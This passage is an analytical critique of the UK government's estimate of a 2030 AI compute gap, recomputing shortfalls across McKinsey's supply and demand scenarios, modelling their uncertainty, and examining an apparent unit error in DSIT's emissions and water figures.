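McKinsey based the 5% British share on expert interviews, which it also used to help convert investment into gigawatts and estimate how many announced projects would fail. Interviews are a good way to discover why companies avoid Britain, but they are a weak basis for a number this important. The annex doesn't give the number of experts, the questions, the range of answers or the method used to combine them, so a reader can't tell whether the 5% was a consensus or one person's view. A structured elicitation would have shown how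 far the experts disagreed about the share.

### Recomputing the gap in 2030

DSIT's text compares all three demand figures with a supply of 3.3 GW. The gap is 1.8 GW with low demand, 3.0 GW with medium demand and 5.2 GW with high demand. The headline "5GW" is the high-demand gap. McKinsey considers medium demand the most likely, so its central estimate of the gap is 3.0 GW, of which 2.7 GW is for AI.

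The annex also has a chart in which medium-scenario supply reaches 5.3 GW in 2030 (3.2 GW for AI and 2.1 GW for everything else). The chart is probably not a misprint, because its 2035 total of 8.5 GW matches the annex's table of supply scenarios. With 5.3 GW of supply, low demand gives a surplus of 0.2 GW, medium demand a gap of 1.0 GW and high demand a gap of 3.2 GW. The updated annex that DSIT published in April 2026 still has both supply figures, and the department lists no changes to supply.

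The 3.3 GW most likely belongs to McKinsey's low supply scenario. The annex counts nine combinations of scenarios, three for demand times three for supply, so the "base-supply" case that McKinsey expects should be one of the three supply scenarios, and it can't be the medium one. The low scenario reaches 5.4 GW in 2035, and capacity growing towards that at a constant percentage rate from 1.8 GW in 2024 would reach about 3.3 GW in 2030. DSIT also describes 3.3 GW as the outcome "without intervention", which fits the low scenario, where planning and connection delays persist, better than the medium one, which assumes that the country fixes the connection delays.

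This explanation is an inference. The low scenario would reach about 3.7 GW in 2030 if just over half of its growth to 2035 came by then, as in the medium scenario. The two figures could also come from different versions of the model.

The table shows the gap in gigawatts for all nine combinations, with surpluses as negative numbers. DSIT doesn't state the high scenario's supply for 2030, so the last row assumes that supply follows a path of the same shape as in the medium scenario, reaching 11 GW in 2035.

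| Supply in 2030 | Demand of 5.1 GW | Demand of 6.3 GW | Demand of 8.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 GW (probably the low scenario) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 5.3 GW (medium) | −0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| About 6.6 GW (high, estimated) | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.9 |

The headline shortfall is the largest of the nine estimates, three of which are surpluses. The gap is 2 GW smaller in the second row than in the first, and the main difference between those rows is whether data centres still wait years for a grid connection. The British estimate therefore depends largely on what is assumed about the connection queue.

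### Does the work have to run in Britain?

The annex's yearly figures begin in 2025 with medium demand of 2.4 GW and medium supply of 1.8 GW, so British data centres could not meet a quarter of British demand. DSIT still concludes that current supply meets "sovereign demand", meaning work that has to stay in the country, so the unmet quarter presumably ran abroad.

Data centres abroad could fill much of the 2030 gap too, because most training can run overseas, unlike work on health records or defence. The annex doesn't give the share of 2030 demand that must be served in Britain. A supply of 3.3 GW would cover 52% of medium demand, so British data centres could handle all the work that must stay in the country if it made up less than about half of demand and they gave it priority. But nobody can force private data centres to prioritise that work, and some of their customers are foreign.

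DSIT's demand figures also exclude any significant growth in training the most advanced models in Britain, and such growth would widen the gap. A single large training site could add a gigawatt or more to demand.

### What has happened to British supply since

The House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) put British capacity at about 2 GW in November 2026. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* counted about 1.6 GW in the spring, with just over 8 GW more in planning or under construction. Neither figure helps much in choosing between the supply scenarios, because the medium scenario has 2.1 GW in 2026 and steady growth towards the low scenario's 2035 total gives 2.2 GW. The two don't differ clearly until 2028, when the medium scenario reaches about 3.6 GW and the low one about 2.7 GW.

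On Computer Weekly's count, developers would have to finish about 21% of the 8 GW by 2030 for capacity to reach 3.3 GW, and about 46% for it to reach 5.3 GW. Both completion rates are plausible. *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026) cites a figure from the energy regulator Ofgem that 71 projects needing 20 GW already have a financial commitment. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that applications in the connection queue total about 73 GW. With a PUE of 1.3, filling a 3 GW gap in IT load would take 3.9 GW from the grid, which is about a fifth of the power the committed projects need and about a twentieth of the queue.

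Timing is the greater problem, because a project can have land and investors and still add no capacity by 2030. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes how Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project, citing energy costs and uncertain regulation, according to City AM's *Britain's data centres are eating the grid*.

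The government is trying to increase supply. In October 2026 it published the Data Centre Covenant, which offers "strategic" data centres faster grid connections if they meet tests on energy costs, security, local benefits and similar matters. It has also designated five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 MW. If each zone added 500 MW to the 3.3 GW, supply would be 5.8 GW and the medium gap would shrink to 0.5 GW, though McKinsey's figures may already include some of the zones' capacity. As with the EPA's 2007 projection, the forecast may prompt action that prevents the shortfall it predicts, so a small gap in 2030 would not show that the "without intervention" forecast was bad.

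Accounts differ on what the demand estimate covers. Clark and colleagues say that Britain will need around 6 GW of data-centre capacity, which matches the 6.3 GW for all computing in McKinsey's medium scenario. The Legal 500 describes the same 6 GW as AI capacity alone, about 1.5 GW more than AI's share in that scenario. Subtracting McKinsey's AI supply, which its figures imply is about 1.8 GW, from 6 GW would give an AI gap of 4.2 GW instead of 2.7 GW. DSIT may have added to the confusion, because the annex also gives 6 GW as the AI capacity that the Growth Zones could deliver by 2030.

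### Why the gap is less certain than demand or supply

Suppose that demand in 2030 is 6.3 GW with a standard deviation of 1.2 GW. Suppose supply is 4.3 GW, halfway between DSIT's two figures, with a standard deviation of 0.8 GW, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each standard deviation is about 19% of its average. The average gap is 2.0 GW, and its standard deviation is

σ(gap) = √(σD² + σS² − 2ρσDσS)

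where σD and σS are the standard deviations of demand and supply. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two move together, from −1 to 1. If they are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation of the gap is 1.44 GW, or 72% of the average gap. Subtracting removed most of the quantity and left the errors. If demand turned out 10% lower than expected and supply 10% higher, the gap would fall by more than half, from 2.0 to 0.9 GW.

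| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of any gap | Chance of more than 3 GW | Chance of more than 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.74 GW | 87% | 28% | 4% |
| 0 | 1.44 GW | 92% | 24% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.86 GW | 99% | 12% | under 0.1% |

A positive correlation between supply and demand makes a large shortfall less likely, because supply tends to be high when demand is high. It also makes a surplus less likely, so some shortfall becomes more likely.

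There are good reasons to expect demand and supply to be positively correlated. Developers build when customers sign leases, and a disappointing year for AI would reduce both. McKinsey also uses forecasts of chip orders in both its demand and its supply figures. But Britain's connection queue pushes the correlation towards zero, because it limits supply however much customers want. A worldwide boom might even reduce British supply if cloud companies sent their scarce chips to cheaper countries.

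Pairing a demand scenario with a supply scenario assumes a correlation between demand and supply. If both are low, both medium or both high, the British gap is 1.8, 1.0 or 1.9 GW respectively, a narrow range. DSIT's headline estimate pairs high demand with what is probably low supply, as if the two moved in opposite directions.

But the correlation matters less than the unexplained difference between DSIT's two supply figures. The next table keeps the same standard deviations and changes only the average supply.

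| Average supply | Chance of a gap above 3 GW, independent | Chance of a gap above 3 GW, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 GW | 50% | 50% |
| 4.3 GW | 24% | 12% |
| 5.3 GW | 8% | 1% |

These probabilities depend on invented standard deviations, which may be too small. In McKinsey's medium scenario, British demand grows about 23% a year from 2024 to 2030. If that rate were wrong by eight percentage points, as the EPA's was in 2007, demand in 2030 could be anywhere from 4.2 to 9.2 GW. With a supply of 3.3 GW, the gap would be between 0.9 and 5.9 GW. McKinsey's high scenario is also 2.2 GW above the medium one, while its low scenario is only 1.2 GW below it, so a bell curve probably understates the chance of a very large gap.

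A panel could estimate the correlation between supply and demand directly. The facilitator would ask each expert to forecast 2030 supply twice, first assuming demand of 5 GW and then 8 GW. An expert who gives the same figure both times thinks the queue determines how much gets built, while one whose figure rises by 2 GW thinks developers can respond to demand.

### A correction of about a thousandfold

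The 2025 version of the annex also put greenhouse gas emissions from AI computing at 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide "by 2035", less than 0.05% of the country's projected total. Gabbatiss pointed out that this was far too low for the 11.2 GW of AI computing in the high scenario. The estimate implied less than 2 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while the government's 2030 target for the whole grid is 50 grams. Even if gas supplied only 5% of the electricity, emissions would be around 2 million tonnes a year.

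DSIT deleted the estimate after Gabbatiss asked about it, and published a new one in April 2026. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) lists the changes. Cumulative emissions from 2025 to 2035 are now estimated at 34 to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the national total. DSIT attributed the change to "new analysis" and routine review.

Computer Weekly read the old figures as annual and the new ones as ten-year totals, so it described the correction as about 100-fold. The old version's chart suggests a simpler error, that somebody read thousands of tonnes as tonnes. Its vertical axis is labelled in thousands and runs to 160,000, so the highest estimate, about 142,000, would mean 142 million tonnes. In that case, the model's real output was 25 to 142 million tonnes over the period, which is close to the new range. The correction would then be about a thousandfold, and the original model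 may have been roughly right.

The water figures appear to have a similar error, even after the correction. DSIT now projects that British AI computing will use 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The 2025 version quoted an estimate that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027, so the lowest British figure for 2035 is at least 15 times the world estimate for 2027. If the unit should be litres, the projection would be 0.1 to 0.5 billion cubic metres, which is believable.

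These errors are not direct evidence against the compute gap, because the emissions model takes its demand from McKinsey's projections and the errors came later. But an implausible number stayed in an official annex for eight months, even though dividing it by the electricity used would have exposed it, and the two supply figures have been there longer.

### Do departments plan for the same demand?

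Gabbatiss also reported that, according to the government's plan for meeting its 2035 climate target, growth in AI was "not factored into" the emissions projections, even though DSIT was projecting a sevenfold rise in computing in its high scenario. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, has said that models of overall growth in electricity demand include new data centres. Both statements could be true if the models include some data centres but far fewer than DSIT expects.

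This affects the gap because supply depends partly on electricity planning. McKinsey took the expected growth in power supply partly from scenarios by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans Britain's grid. If NESO allows for fewer data centres than DSIT expects, Britain will build too few connections, and the plan will cause part of the shortage. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, a think-tank report that accepts DSIT's estimate of the compute gap, asks the government to make NESO include DSIT's demand estimate in its national plans.

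Forecasts of electricity use don't match the supply projection either. Clark and colleagues report that data centres use about 2.5% of British electricity and that their consumption should rise fourfold by 2030. In DSIT's projection without intervention, capacity rises only 1.8-fold, so consumption could quadruple only if data centres used more than twice as much electricity per unit of capacity as they do today. Estimates of current use also differ, with City AM citing an industry body's figure of 6%.

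### The follow-up study

DSIT has commissioned a new study of British demand for AI compute up to 2035 from Technopolis and London Economics (not London Economics International). According to techUK's *Call for input*, the study should also identify what currently limits access to compute. Neither consultancy appears to have published results by early December 2026.

In their questionnaire *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, Technopolis & London Economics ask organisations how many GPUs they use, how they expect their use to grow and what obstacles they face. Each organisation or research group gives one response, and the consultancies publish only totals. McKinsey's estimate starts from industry spending, so a count that starts from users would be a valuable check on it.

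The study is still a survey, not a Delphi study, and collecting one answer per organisation hides disagreement within the organisation. Respondents can report their current use well, but few know what they will need in 2035, which depends on a future price of compute that nobody can tell them. Organisations short of compute also have the most reason to respond.

TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that when the government's Sovereign AI Fund offered compute to startups, over 200 applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Running all of those hours within three months would take about 31,000 GPUs, or 0.04 GW at 1,275 watts each, which is a little over 1% of the 3 GW gap. Startups are a small part of the market, but the comparison shows how much of the projected gap depends on large companies and consumers, the groups this kind of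 survey is least likely to capture.

### Worldwide claims of shortage and surplus

The TechRadar article, written by an employee of a company that sells GPU capacity, contains claims of both shortage and surplus. As rents rose in 2026, CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, raised its prices and lengthened its minimum contracts from one year to three. One startup had already signed for GPUs when the seller told it to wait another three months, because a bigger customer had offered three times the price. Yet an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters found that their GPUs were busy only 5% of the time on average.

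The claims differ on whether rented but idle chips count as spare. Suppose customers rent 3 GW of chips and keep them 5% busy. At 20%, the level that Smith and colleagues assume for inference servers, the same work would fit on 0.75 GW and free the other 2.25 GW. Customers hold on to idle chips partly because they fear a shortage, which makes the shortage worse. If that fear eased, capacity could become available quickly. The 5% figure is probably a poor guide to how busy chips are at the large AI developers, which own or rent most of the newest chips and have strong reasons to keep them busy.

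Forecasts for later years also conflict because they assume different combinations of demand and supply. Epoch AI warned of a possible crunch because token use was growing faster than the output of the world's chips. Strategy& estimated that 50 to 60 GW of data centres would be idle by 2030, but it paired medium demand with high supply, the reverse of DSIT's headline pairing. Using medium demand and high supply for the British figures would turn the 5 GW gap into a surplus of about 0.3 GW.

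The surplus depends mainly on the assumption that developers will keep building when demand falls short of their hopes. This is possible because data centres have long lead times, so one that a company commits to in 2027 may open in 2029 whatever has happened to AI by then. Epoch AI's crunch depends instead on how quickly the computation per token falls.

The two forecasts also measure different things. Epoch AI counts the tokens that chips can produce, while Strategy& measures data centres and their power supply in gigawatts. If the memory shortage kept production of AI servers at the IEA's limit of about 25 GW a year, filling 50 to 60 GW of empty data centres would take more than two years. Both forecasts could therefore come true, with finished data centres standing empty while customers wait for chips.
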